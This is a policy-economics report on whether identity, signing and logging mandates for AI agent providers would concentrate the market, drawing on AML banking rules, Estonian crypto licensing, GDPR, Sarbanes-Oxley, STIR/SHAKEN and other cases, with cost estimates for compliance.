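The number of small banks in the sample fell from 533 before the Patriot Act to 350 after it. This doesn't show that the Act closed 183 banks, because some of them will have merged or grown into the next size class, and the number of small banks was falling across the country anyway. The study has no comparison group of banks that weren't subject to the law, and it can't separate AML costs from anything else that raised small banks' expenses after 2001.

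Dolar and Shughart cite an estimate that an AML compliance officer can cost a bank $500,000 a year, which is more than a third of the average small bank's profit in their data (about $1.4 million). The smallest institutions in GAO's sample evidently managed without hiring one, and a bank that gives the job to an existing employee pays far less.

### Estonia's crypto licences

Estonia first gave out cryptocurrency licences freely, then enforced identity checks. From November 2017, firms needed a licence from the Estonian Financial Intelligence Unit (FIU), the country's anti-money-laundering authority, to exchange or store cryptocurrency for customers. At first, the FIU could refuse an applicant for little other than a criminal record. The yearly counts come from the FIU's *The Risks Related to Virtual Asset Service Providers in Estonia* (2022).

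| Period | New licences | Licences voided | In force at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 November 2017 to end of 2018 | 1,130 | 37 | 603 |
| 2019 | 1,305 | 97 | 1,234 |
| 2020 | 325 | 1,808 | 473 |
| 2021 | 86 | 329 | 381 |

(The flows don't add up to the totals, perhaps because many firms at first held separate licences for exchange and storage.)

Estonia's parliament tightened the law in March 2020 and again in March 2022. Fintech Baltic's *100 Active Authorisations in Estonia for Providing Virtual Asset Services* reports that only 100 virtual asset licences were left by 1 May 2023. After the second change, firms had given up nearly 200 licences and the Financial Intelligence Unit had revoked about as many. The law firm Sorainen reported that only four new licences had been issued under the new rules. Chambers' *Fintech 2026* puts the number of remaining firms at around 50. That is a 96%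 fall from 1,234.

The fall in licences overstates how much competition identity checks removed, because most licence holders were doing little or no business. The Estonian FIU says it voided so many licences in 2020 mainly because many holders had not started trading within six months. In its 2021 survey, 173 of the 513 licence holders that replied had not begun trading and another 87 had almost no business, which left 253 active firms. A similar survey covering early 2019 drew on 280 firms, so the number doing real business barely changed while the number of licences fell by more than two-thirds.

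Counting licences greatly exaggerates the change in concentration, partly because the business was already concentrated. Fifteen firms handled 87% of the €20.3 billion that passed through the 253 active firms in the year to July 2021. Two of them handled more than €5 billion each, and their shares alone put the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) at 1,200 or more. If the other 238 firms had all closed and their customers had spread across the fifteen in proportion to size, the index would have risen by a little under a third.

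The second tightening is harder to dismiss because it affected firms that had customers. Along with new identity checks, the 2022 law raised the minimum share capital to at least €100,000, a fixed cost that a large exchange would hardly notice. Nobody seems to have published the surviving firms' market shares, so we can't say how much business moved to the largest.

Estonia's experience also gives reason to doubt that a cheap public register would make unknown agent providers trustworthy. The Estonian FIU found that company-formation agents were marketing the licence abroad as a mark of quality. About two-thirds of licensed firms had first registered at four addresses in Tallinn, and the same person was often the official contact for many of them. Nearly three-quarters of the active firms reported no suspicious transactions in 2021. The licence made firms look accountable when the state could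 not check whether they were. A register that let agent providers vouch for themselves, as Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act would allow, could have the same effect.

Revoking a licence may not shut down the business. The exchange Garantex lost its Estonian licence in February 2022, according to the Estonian FIU's *Garantex Europe OÜ lost right to provide virtual currency services*, but it kept operating from Russia until police in several countries seized its systems in 2025. Unlike a bank with branches, a crypto exchange can change countries without most of its customers noticing, and an agent provider could do the same.

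### How much carries over to AI agents

The US study measures a shift from small to large banks within counties, which isn't the same as market concentration. If a national bank opens in a town with two equal local banks and takes a third of the business, the local HHI falls from 5,000 to 3,333, even though banking has become more concentrated nationally. Ağca and colleagues don't compute a local or national HHI. AI agents have no such local markets, so a similar shift towards large providers would raise concentration directly.

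The county comparison also misses any effect that AML enforcement had on all counties equally. If the crackdown hurt small banks in rural Iowa as well as in Miami, the comparison captures only the extra harm in Miami. The national effect could therefore be larger than three small banks in a hundred, but the study doesn't show how much larger.

The national decline in bank numbers has too many other causes to isolate the effect of AML rules. The number of US commercial banks fell from 5,338 in 2015 to 3,914 in 2024, according to Siems, but it had been falling for decades. States and Congress had removed limits on branching across state lines, the 2008 crisis had closed hundreds of banks, and customers had moved online. Siems and Ross, who favour lighter rules for small banks, concede in *Too Small to Scale* that regulation is "not the only culprit". AML rules are probably not the main regulatory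 cause either. A 2016 study by Cyree, as summarised by Siems, found that small banks' costs rose modestly after the Patriot Act and much more after the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 overhaul of financial regulation.

Enforcement mattered at least as much as the rules. The Patriot Act's identity checks were eleven years old when the 2012 crackdown began, and Estonia's register emptied only when the FIU began to void licences. An agent logging law might therefore have little effect on the market for years and then a sudden one after the first large fine. The fine would probably also lead providers to log and check far more than the law requires, as banks did when they hired thousands of compliance staff. The study can't rule out another explanation for large banks' gains, which is that prosecutors can be reluctant to charge them.

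AML costs are mostly labour. A clerk copies a passport, an analyst reads an alert, and a manager signs a report, so a small bank can do less of this work. Logging what an AI agent does is mostly done by software, so it should cost far less per customer. But a larger share of the cost comes up front, which is harder on small firms unless they can rent the software.

Banks can also cut anti-money-laundering costs by turning customers away, as many near the Mexican border did. An agent provider could likewise refuse risky users.

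The US study is mainly about banks that already existed, so Estonia is a better guide to how many start-ups a mandate might keep from launching. New crypto licences there fell from 1,305 in 2019 to 86 in 2021, then to a handful. Some of the missing applicants would have been shell companies and others real start-ups, in unknown proportions.

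## What other compliance and identity rules did to markets

Anti-money-laundering enforcement seems to have moved some business from small US banks to large ones, but banking is an unusual industry, so the effects of other rules are a useful check. Some, such as the EU's privacy law, raised compliance costs for firms of every kind. Others required telephone companies, app developers or websites to prove who they were. These identity rules are closer to what governments want from AI agent providers, but economists have studied them much less.

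### Websites and their vendors after the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how firms collect, store and share personal data. It took effect on 25 May 2018, with fines of up to 4% of a firm's worldwide revenue. *Privacy & market concentration* (2022) studied its effect on the vendors that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics, videos and social media buttons. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg loaded more than 27,000 popular websites 14 times between May and December 2018, through a connection that appeared to be in France, and recorded which vendors each site used. They defined a vendor's market share as its share of all the links between websites and vendors.

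| | Just before | One week after | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors per website | 14.5 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| HHI, all vendors | 146 | 171 | 146 |
| HHI, advertising | 348 | 436 | 367 |
| HHI, privacy compliance tools | 3,925 | 4,116 | 5,985 |

(Some sites failed to load on some dates, so the baselines differ slightly between comparisons.)

Concentration rose by 17% in a week, too short a time for many small vendors to go out of business. The rise came from websites choosing which vendors to keep. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a rival, then dropped one, kept Google 98.9% of the time. Concentration among vendors other than Google and Facebook fell slightly. Visitors' consent choices don't explain the pattern, because the concentration index rose by 25 points both at sites with a consent tool and at sites without one.

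This is the best evidence for the worry that shops would admit only agents from well-known providers. A website risks a fine if its vendor mishandles data, and it loses little by dropping an obscure vendor. A shop liable for the agents it served would be in much the same position.

The overall rise in concentration had disappeared by the end of 2018, though advertising was still 6.3% more concentrated than before. Regulators fined nobody in this industry until December 2020, so websites may have decided that the risk was small and gone back to their old vendors. This is hard to confirm because the GDPR covers firms anywhere that serve people in the EU, which leaves no clean comparison group, and because vendor use had already grown by 6% in the year before the deadline. Johnson and colleagues therefore put most weight on the first week.

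The concentration in privacy compliance tools lasted longer. Websites more than doubled their use of these tools, and the two largest vendors' share rose from 83% to 92%. The category was tiny, with about one vendor for every fifty sites, so a few decisions could shift these figures. Still, the increase suggests that a new rule can create a concentrated market in the services firms buy to comply with it.

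### Apps that never launched

Start-ups that a rule discourages don't appear in market shares, but app stores publish enough data to count some of them. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of available apps left the store when the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new launches fell by 47%.

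They explain that the developer of an existing app knows what it earns, so the apps that leave are mostly the ones with few users. A developer planning a new app can only guess at its revenue, so if the GDPR raises costs and lowers expected revenue, some developers give up on apps that would have become popular. Consistent with this, NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* reports that successful new apps fell by more than 40%. Using a model of the app market, Janßen and colleagues estimate that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps.

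That estimate compares the market before and after the law, again without an unaffected group for comparison, so it would also include the effects of anything else that changed in the Play Store at the time. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had developed. These shares are well below the estimated one-third and one-half, although the survey missed developers who had quit. The GDPR probably did reduce entry substantially, but perhaps by less than the headline figures.

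Janßen and colleagues did not calculate an HHI. Losing thousands of unused apps would hardly change it, but losing a future market leader could change it a lot years later.

### What the GDPR cost larger and smaller firms

Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024) had a better comparison group in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*. They used seven years of records from a large cloud company to compare firms operating only in the EU with similar firms operating only in the US. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the EU firms stored 26% less data and used 15% less computing than the US firms.

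To express this as a cost, the study estimated how easily firms can replace data with computing (not very easily) and calculated what rise in the price of data would have made them cut back as they did. The result was 22%. Because data is a small part of most firms' spending, total production costs rose by only about 0.6% for software firms and 0.1% for manufacturers. Larger firms saw smaller increases.

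These figures cover only costs that vary with the amount of data, not fixed costs such as paying a lawyer to interpret the law, which matter most for concentration. They also exclude multinational companies. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022) reports that the GDPR reduced small technology companies' profits almost twice as much as the average firm's, while large technology companies' profits were relatively unaffected.

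### Sarbanes-Oxley and the cost of being public

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 makes publicly traded companies assess their internal financial controls, and makes many of them pay an outside auditor to check the assessment. In a 2006 report, GAO found that companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue in 2004, compared with $0.13 at companies worth more than $1 billion. Audits have always cost small companies relatively more, so the Act explains only part of that gap.

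Companies with less than $75 million of shares in public hands could comply later with section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. In a 2010 study, the economist Peter Iliev compared companies on either side of that line and found that section 404 roughly doubled audit fees for those just above it and, on balance, lowered the market value of small firms.

In 2010 the delay became a permanent exemption from the outside audit of controls, and some companies tried to stay small enough to qualify. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman found in 2009 that exempt firms had invested less and paid out more cash to shareholders, which is consistent with trying not to grow. Ewens, Xiao and Xu later found unusually many companies just below several regulatory thresholds. They estimated that disclosure and governance rules cost the median public company 4.1% of its market value, but that these costs explain only a small part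 of the fall in the number of US public companies, which began in the 1990s.

A company that leaves the stock market can keep selling its products, so Sarbanes-Oxley could reduce the number of public companies without concentrating any product market. An agent provider that couldn't meet an identity mandate would have no equivalent way to stay in business legally.

The Act's effect on auditors is a closer parallel. Firms that audit public companies had to register with a new oversight board and accept inspections. DeFond and Lennox found in 2011 that more than 600 small auditors left the market, that they had been of lower quality than those that stayed, and that their former clients then got stricter audits. Those clients were probably better off. The exits can hardly have changed concentration by value, because the Big Four accounting firms already audited companies responsible for about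 99% of public companies' sales.

### Compliance cost across the whole economy

Each of these studies concerns one law. Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, tried to measure the cost of all US regulation. They scored 19,636 job tasks by how closely each related to regulation, then used job and wage data from about 1.2 million workplaces between 2002 and 2014 to estimate the share of each firm's wages spent on compliance. On their narrowest definition, the average was 1.34%.

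This share rises until firms have about 500 employees and then falls, whereas fixed costs alone would make it fall steadily as firms grow. The share is 47% higher at mid-sized firms than at the smallest firms and 18% higher than at the largest. Trebbi and colleagues attribute the rise to laws that exempt small firms or treat them lightly. The fall is consistent with fixed costs, since large firms can hand the work to specialists. Softer enforcement against small firms does not seem to explain the pattern.

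For AI agents, this suggests that exemptions can shift the burden from the smallest providers to those just starting to compete with the leaders. A mandate without exemptions, like the logging duty in the EU's AI Act, would burden the smallest providers most.

The measure is less useful for start-ups. It covers only existing firms, and it leaves out one-time set-up costs and work bought from outside lawyers and consultants. According to surveys that Trebbi and colleagues cite, outside advisers account for only 2.8% of compliance costs in the US securities industry and 8.7% in manufacturing. But small banks rely on consultants much more than larger banks do, and a three-person agent provider would probably also rely on them more than a larger provider would.

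### Signing telephone calls

STIR/SHAKEN, the US system for authenticating phone calls, is the nearest existing equivalent to an agent ID mandate. Fraudsters often fake the number that appears on the recipient's phone, and STIR/SHAKEN makes the caller's phone company sign for it. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) describes the process:

1. A carrier gets a token from the policy administrator, a company called iconectiv.
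2. It shows the token to an approved certificate issuer, which gives it a digital certificate.
3. When a customer makes a call, the carrier signs the caller's number and adds a grade. An A means that it knows the customer and that the customer may use that number, a B that it knows only the customer, and a C that it can vouch for neither.
4. The recipient's carrier checks the signature with the signing carrier's public key, and can use the result in deciding whether to block the call or label it as spam.

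The signature identifies the carrier, not the caller, much as Web Bot Auth identifies an agent's provider and not its user.

Congress required carriers to adopt the system by 30 June 2021, where their networks could support it. The FCC gave carriers with 100,000 lines or fewer two more years, to protect small firms from hardship. But this extension also covered the firms the rule most needed to reach. The FCC found that small carriers without their own network facilities were likely sources of illegal robocalls, and it later cut their extension by a year (FCC, *Wireline Competition Bureau Performs Required Evaluation of STIR/SHAKEN Implementation Extensions*, 2025).

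An exemption for older equipment remains because older networks can't carry the signatures. This exemption seems to matter more than any based on carrier size. TNS (2026), which sells services to phone companies, found that carriers signed 85% of the traffic between the largest networks in 2025 but only 17.5% of the traffic between smaller ones. Smalley reports in *AI robocall scams rise as small carriers lag on anti-spoofing rules* that TNS attributes the gap to "real cost and infrastructure barriers".

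Joining the system is cheap by comparison. STI-GA (2026), the industry body that governs it, charges carriers between $450 and $97,500 a year. Between those limits, the fee is about $27 per million dollars of revenue, so carriers with less than roughly $17 million in revenue pay the minimum. A carrier with $1 million in revenue pays 17 times the standard rate, but this is less than 0.05% of its revenue. Some carriers also have to file federal revenue reports for the first time to get a token, which can bring extra scrutiny, according to *FCC’s Looming STIR/SHAKEN Requirements May Raise USF Obligations and Exposure*.

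The number of newly authorised carriers rose from a little over 100 in 2024 to more than 550 in 2025, bringing the total above 1,900. Most of the newcomers had probably been in business already. A rule in the Federal Register (2025), effective from 18 September, requires each carrier to have its own token and certificate. Previously, a carrier could let another company sign its calls with that company's certificate. Carriers can still pay someone else to run the signing software, provided they decide the grades themselves. A mandate for AI agents could likewise let small providers outsource the technical work while requiring each to have its own identity.

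Nobody seems to have published market shares for carriers before and after the mandate, so its effect on concentration is unknown. However, the growth in authorised carriers shows that signing was feasible for hundreds of small firms. In 2025, 99 carriers lost their tokens over unpaid fees, and 40 of them later paid and got them back.

The number of certificate issuers fell instead. The year 2025 began with 15 approved issuers. One left when a company closed its service, and none joined because every applicant failed STI-GA's review. The FCC counted 11 in April 2026, although the two bodies may count differently.

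### Did the unwanted calls stop?

Americans received 52.5 billion robocalls in 2025, compared with 52.8 billion in 2024, according to Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing*. The annual total has been between about 50 and 55 billion for five years. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026) reports that volume by midsummer 2026 was about 13% below the previous year, but July had the highest monthly total in a year. Many of these calls are legal, such as appointment reminders. ConsumerAffairs' *US robocall volume reaches one year high in July* (2026) reports that 49% were telemarketing or suspected scams.

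There is no way to know how many calls there would have been without signatures, and fraud might have grown. The grades clearly don't separate good callers from bad ones, though. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) looked at the ten authorised carriers with the highest share of robocalls among their signed calls. These carriers gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed. Only 54.8% of all calls arrived with a signature, and that was a record. (TransNexus sells call-authentication software, and its figures come from its customers.)

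Signatures have been more useful for tracing calls to their source. In 2025 the originating carrier had signed the call in 65% of the industry's investigations into suspicious calls, according to TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025*. A signature makes tracing faster, but somebody still has to act on the result. In May 2026 the FCC proposed setting stricter conditions for an A attestation, repealing the remaining exemptions and making carriers check more carefully on the companies that pass calls to them.

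Many carriers joined, but some vouched for callers they should have refused. This suggests that the number of firms that join an agent ID scheme is a poor way to judge it.

### Android's developer verification

In August 2025, Google announced that phones running its certified version of Android would stop installing apps from developers whose identity it had not verified, including apps from outside its Play Store. The rule was to start in September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, with other countries to follow from 2027. Google gave fraud as its reason, saying it had found more than 50 times as much malware in apps from the wider internet as in the Play Store.

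A developer gives Google a legal name, address, email and phone number, and sometimes a government ID. Companies also need a business identification number. The developer then registers each app's name and proves control of the key that signs it. The one-time $25 fee is unlikely to keep many developers out.

F-Droid, a volunteer-run store for open-source apps, said the rule could end its project. Many of its apps come from people who don't want to give Google their names, and F-Droid can't make them register. It also refuses to register the apps in its own name, because that would take control of them away from their authors. A rival store would therefore depend on Google's approval of every developer whose apps it carries. Small agent providers could make the same complaint if a large platform with its own agents decided who counts as verified.

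Google then made concessions. It planned free accounts for students and hobbyists who share apps with a small number of devices, and a way for experienced users to install unverified apps after several warnings and a one-day wait. The wait is meant to hinder scammers who talk victims through an installation by phone. F-Droid and its allies kept campaigning against the rule, and a volunteer-run app store could well lose most of its potential users at the first warning.

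It is too early to measure the effect on the app market, and an earlier tightening of the Play Store's own rules offers only a hint. The analytics firm Appfigures found that the number of apps there fell from about 3.4 million at the start of 2024 to about 1.8 million in April 2025, after Google expanded identity checks and testing requirements. But Google also banned apps that did almost nothing, which could explain much of the fall, and the number of new releases was rising again by 2025.

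### Web certificates

By contrast, browsers' warnings about unencrypted sites had not driven small sites off the web by January 2019. Free certificates from Let's Encrypt alone covered 223 million domain names by then. In 2013, an internet scan led by Zakir Durumeric at the University of Michigan had found a few million certificates that browsers trusted.

Certificate issuance was already concentrated. Durumeric and colleagues found that three companies had issued about 75% of trusted certificates, which means an HHI of at least about 1,875 even if the three had equal shares. By 2019 Let's Encrypt had more valid certificates than all the other trusted issuers combined, which by itself puts the HHI above 2,500.

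Let's Encrypt charges nothing, although that number would normally indicate the power to raise prices. Its method for requesting certificates automatically is an open standard that other issuers also support, so a website can usually switch by changing a setting. The larger danger is that one issuer's mistake or outage can affect a great many sites at once.

### What separates the cases

Concentration rose fastest where one company was liable for another's conduct. Websites removed small vendors because doing so quickly reduced their legal risk. US phone carriers mostly had to do the compliance work themselves, and hundreds of small ones joined the system. So a law that made shops liable for the agents they admit would probably favour large agent providers more than a law that required each provider to get its own certificate, even if the second law involved more paperwork.

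A credential's price affects the firms that need it more than the firms that issue it. Free certificates let millions of small websites comply, but F-Droid's developers objected to a $25 scheme because of what they had to disclose and to whom. Both telephony and the web have few issuers, although phone carriers pay for certificates and websites often don't. Vetting keeps new issuers out, and they can earn little where certificates are free. A government that wants many agent providers should expect few identity issuers and make it easy to switch between them.

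Exemptions caused different problems. The FCC's delay sheltered carriers that were likely sources of illegal calls, and the Sarbanes-Oxley threshold gave companies a reason to stay small. The damage was greater in telephony, because a caller who wanted to avoid the rule could move to an exempt carrier. An AI agent could change providers even more easily, so exempting small agent providers would give the people with the most to hide a good reason to choose those providers.

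## What compliance would cost an agent provider

Banks, websites and phone companies do different work from agent providers, and no provider seems to have published what it spends on logging its agents and tying them to legal persons. An estimate therefore has to start from the tasks a mandate would create.

| Task | What the provider does | What the cost depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying users | Checks a passport or company record | A system to build, then users |
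| Issuing and revoking agent IDs | Creates and registers keys, and cancels them when an agent retires or someone steals a key | A system to build, then agents |
| Signing actions | Attaches a signature to each request | Actions |
| Storing and protecting logs | Keeps records for the legal period and stops anyone altering them | A system to build, then actions |
| Answering official requests | Checks that a request is lawful and finds the records | Users, roughly |
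| Audits | Pays outsiders to test its systems | Mostly fixed |
| Legal work | Works out what the rules require | Fixed for each country |
| Incident reports | Investigates and tells the regulator | Mostly fixed, then actions |

The cost of an agent ID depends on its legal status. A cryptographic key costs nothing to generate. But *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper, proposes that agents act through "A-corps", company-like entities with a public record of who owns them, and suggests that governments may eventually have to require this for capable agents. If registering an A-corp cost $50, registering one for each of 10 million users would cost $500 million.

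### Where €400,000 and 17% come from

Two estimates of the cost of complying with the EU's AI Act come up repeatedly: up to 17% on top of the cost of an AI system, and up to €400,000. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) and *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) give both figures without the assumptions behind them. The figures come from the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which the think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone wrote before there was a draft law. The Commission published the study in April 2021.

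The study took €170,000 as the price of a typical AI system and estimated the yearly cost of five duties.

| Duty | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and record-keeping | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The total is a yearly cost, but the 17% compares it with a one-off price of €170,000. The figure also assumes a firm that does none of this work already. After allowing for what firms would do anyway, the study projected that the cost would fall to €18,629, or 11%, by 2025. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) objects that a critic applied the 17% to all AI spending, when the main duties cover only high-risk systems, which CEPS assumed were about a tenth of the total. However, the study may have underestimated labour costs. It valued staff time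 at €32 an hour, which most of the experts at its own workshop thought too low for AI specialists.

Very little of this total is for identity or logging. The record-keeping cost includes 37 hours of staff time and a twentieth of a data officer's year, but that work covers training data and technical documents, not a running log of what the system does. The study put registration at €200 per product.

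The €400,000 figure spread through a 2021 press release from the Center for Data Innovation, which Tech Monitor describes as part of a pro-industry US think tank. Mueller, in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, wrote that a small business with a turnover of €10 million would pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product and lose about 40% of its profits. CEPS thinks Mueller added the top estimate for setting up a quality management system, €330,000, to a year's upkeep of €71,400. (A quality management system is a firm's documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products.)

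Those amounts are for a firm with 100 employees that has no such system. They come from one expert at Philips, who drew on the rules for medical devices. Six of the 11 respondents to a workshop survey considered them the most realistic estimates. For smaller firms, the study treated half of most set-up costs as fixed and assumed the other half fell with the number of staff.

| Employees | First-year cost | Per employee |
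|---|---|---|
| 100 | €264,000 to €401,000 | €2,600 to €4,000 |
| 50 | €216,000 to €319,000 | €4,300 to €6,400 |
| 5 | €172,000 to €244,000 | €34,000 to €49,000 |

The study gives the figures for 50 and 100 employees, and its formula gives those for five. At 100 employees, about 60% of the cost is fixed, though the half-and-half split was assumed, not measured.

According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff called it "misleading" to count the quality management system because most companies making AI already have one. Mueller defended including it and has the better argument for start-ups, since a five-person company is unlikely to have written procedures of this kind. But the Act as passed lets providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, including hiring tools, assess themselves, and outside reviewers account for €77,000 to €114,000 of the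 100-employee total. The Act also says the quality system should be proportionate to the provider's size. So €400,000 is probably too high even for the firm it described, and it covers a whole product-safety regime.

There is little evidence yet from firms doing compliance work. *From Obligation to Specification* (2026) surveyed 15 practitioners, and seven of them (47%) spent less than 10 hours a month on rules such as the AI Act and the GDPR. The AI Act's high-risk duties had not yet begun when they answered.

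### What signing and logging cost to run

A log is useful in a dispute only if the provider can't secretly rewrite it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a prototype of such a log.

1. The recorder writes an entry for each action. Each entry includes a hash of the one before, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data.
2. After every 100 entries, the recorder combines their hashes into one and links it to the hash of the previous batch.
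3. It publishes the combined hash on a public blockchain. The contents of the log stay private.

The researchers then tampered with a 10,000-entry log at ten places. The links between entries exposed every change except an edit or deletion of the last entry, which the batches caught. Only publication exposed a forked log, meaning a second, internally consistent version. Forking is the kind of tampering a dishonest provider would most want to use, so a mandate that left out publication would save money by dropping the part that makes the log credible to outsiders.

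Other prototypes cover different parts of a mandate. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) checks an agent's signature, certificate and permissions and records its actions. In *Notarized Agents* (2026), the service that an agent contacts signs a receipt. *Proof of Execution* (2026) checks each action against a policy and logs it. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) signs and publishes records that an insurer could use. *AgentDID* (2026) puts agent identities on a blockchain.

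| System | Delay | Storage or fee |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident log | 0.05 ms per action | 512 bytes per action, against 272 for a plain log |
| Signature, certificate and permission checks | 0.17 ms per request | Not reported |
| Signed receipt from the service | 0.45 ms per call | 467 bytes |
| Policy check and log | 2.7 ms per task | 1.1 KB, compressed |
| Signed records for insurance | 49 ms per tool call | Under 1 cent per session |
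| Blockchain identity | 6.5 seconds to authenticate | Under $1 to register, 1.23 KB per credential |

Users would hardly notice any of these delays except blockchain authentication. Even the 49-millisecond delay is 1.3% of the 3.8 seconds the tested agent took for each tool call. If 10 million users' agents each took ten actions a day, signing a receipt for every action would use about 4,600 processor-hours a year, which would cost a few hundred dollars at ordinary cloud prices.

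Publishing the hashes costs more, and the cost depends on how many actions share one publication. *Agent Flight Recorder* puts the cost at $2.30 per 100,000 actions on a cheap secondary network, or 8 cents a year for a user whose agent takes ten actions a day. The same usage would cost $251 a year on the main Ethereum blockchain. The insurance prototype publishes separately for every session, so one session a day would cost between $1.40 and $1.90 a year at the default setting.

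These tests were small. Nguyen and Husain timed their checks on one laptop and did not try heavy loads, and the *Proof of Execution* prototype ran on a single machine. The storage figures also leave out the web pages and documents that an agent reads, which could add 10 to 100 times as much data, according to *Proof of Execution*. A regulator investigating a bad hotel booking would need that material. Storing it would still add little cost. At 110 KB per action, ten actions a day and six months' retention, the logs would cost about 5 cents per user per year if storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte per month.

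### The same mandate for 1,000 users and for 10 million

Suppose a law requires a provider to check each user's identity once, give every agent an ID, sign and log each action, keep the logs for six months, answer official requests, report incidents and pass a yearly audit. The amounts below are assumptions, because nobody has published prices for a mandate like this. An engineer costs $200,000 a year. Building the system in-house takes 1.75 years of engineering time, and one full-time employee handles requests and reports. Officials make one request a year for every 10,000 users, and each takes two hours to answer.

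If the provider buys a service, a vendor checks identities and runs the log, and a part-time consultant does the paperwork. In the last column, the state already has identity records for everyone and issues agent IDs for free, and the provider runs free logging software.

| First-year cost | Built in-house | Bought service | Free public issuer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking users | $200,000 + $1 per user | $5,000 + $1.50 per user | $5,000 |
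| Agent IDs | $50,000 | Part of the service | Free |
| Signing and logs | $100,000 + $0.05 per user | $15,000 + $0.50 per user | $15,000 + $0.05 per user |
| Requests and incident reports | $100,000 + $0.01 per user | $15,000 + $0.01 per user | $15,000 + $0.01 per user |
| Audit | $30,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Legal work | $20,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| **Per user, with 1,000 users** | **$501** | **$52** | **$50** |
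| **Per user, with 10 million users** | **$1.11** | **$2.02** | **$0.07** |

Buying the service cuts the small provider's cost by about 90%. The large provider would build its own system, which is cheaper at its size. The gap between their costs falls from about $500 per user to about $51. The large provider would need more staff and a bigger audit than assumed here, but even ten times the fixed cost would add only 45 cents per user.

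A free public issuer saves the small provider only $2 of its $52. Most of the remaining cost is connecting systems, paperwork, the audit and the lawyer, which free IDs don't remove. The large provider saves nearly all of its $1.11, or about $10 million in total. A government that wanted to help small providers would therefore do more by simplifying the audit or letting small firms vouch for themselves, although self-attestation has obvious problems.

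Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter. The small provider buys the service here and the large one builds.

| Change | 1,000 users | 10 million users |
|---|---|---|
| None | $52 | $1.11 |
| An identity check costs $15, GAO's average for a new bank customer | $66 | $15.11 |
| Agents take ten times as many actions | $57 | $1.56 |
| The law requires a full-time compliance officer | $137 | $1.11 |
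| The audit costs $100,000 | $142 | $1.12 |

The number of users affects compliance cost per user more than any other factor. The purchased service costs $7 per user at 10,000 users and about $2.50 at 100,000, so fixed compliance costs would mostly burden firms in their first years. After the number of users, the price of an identity check matters far more than anything else for a large provider, while a small provider's cost depends most on whether the law requires a full-time employee or an expensive audit.

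In the free-entry model, a start-up with other fixed costs of $200,000 would see them rise by a quarter if it bought the service, and the market would support about eight firms instead of nine. If it had to build everything itself, its fixed costs would rise 3.5-fold and the market would support about four. (Both results leave out the per-user charges.)

### Compliance beside the bill for models

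The size of these costs relative to model spending depends on how heavily people use the agent. If each action costs 1 cent in model fees, ten actions a day cost $36.50 per user per year. The small provider then spends $36,500 a year on models, and the bought compliance service costs it about 40% more than that. The large provider spends $365 million on models and about $11 million, or 3% as much, on compliance.

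If a coding agent uses $100 of model time per user each month, a provider with 1,000 users spends $1.2 million a year on models. Buying a compliance service adds about 4% to that, and building one in-house adds about 42%. The objection that compliance is trivial beside the cost of AI is therefore right for large providers and for agents that do expensive work, but not for a start-up with a cheap calendar assistant. Falling model prices would make compliance a larger share of such a firm's costs.

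### Who gains if compliance becomes a service

The table's in-house costs may be much too high, because AI could do much of the engineering. Nguyen and Husain's checks take about 350 lines of code and the *Agent Flight Recorder* prototype about 1,500, and both teams have released their code. A coding agent could probably adapt either one in days. If engineering cost a tenth of what the table assumes, the small provider's in-house cost would drop from $501 to $186 per user, and nearly all of that $186 would go to staff, audit and lawyers.

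AI could also reduce the paperwork. Marino and Lane propose software with an Inspector that checks an AI system against the law and a Mechanic that repairs whatever fails, repeating until the system passes. They expect such tools to lower the cost of compliance and so help new firms enter the market. The proposal is a design for future research, so no savings have been measured, and a provider could be fined if the Inspector wrongly passed its system. Simpler automated checkers already exist. According to *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026), they appeared because small firms and individual developers often lack legal expertise.

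Compliance software has high fixed costs, so the largest vendor can undercut the rest. Something similar may have happened with privacy compliance tools after the GDPR.

Capacity wouldn't stop one issuer from serving everybody. The prototype registry in *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026) handled more than 19,000 registrations a second, fast enough to register one agent for each of 10 million users in about nine minutes.

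A dominant vendor would have pricing power mainly over small providers. In the worked example, the large provider can build its own system for $1.11 per user, which limits what a vendor can charge it. Building its own would cost the small provider $501 per user, so only competition between vendors keeps its price near $52. Cheaper in-house software would help small providers even if few used it, because a vendor would have to charge less than the in-house system costs.

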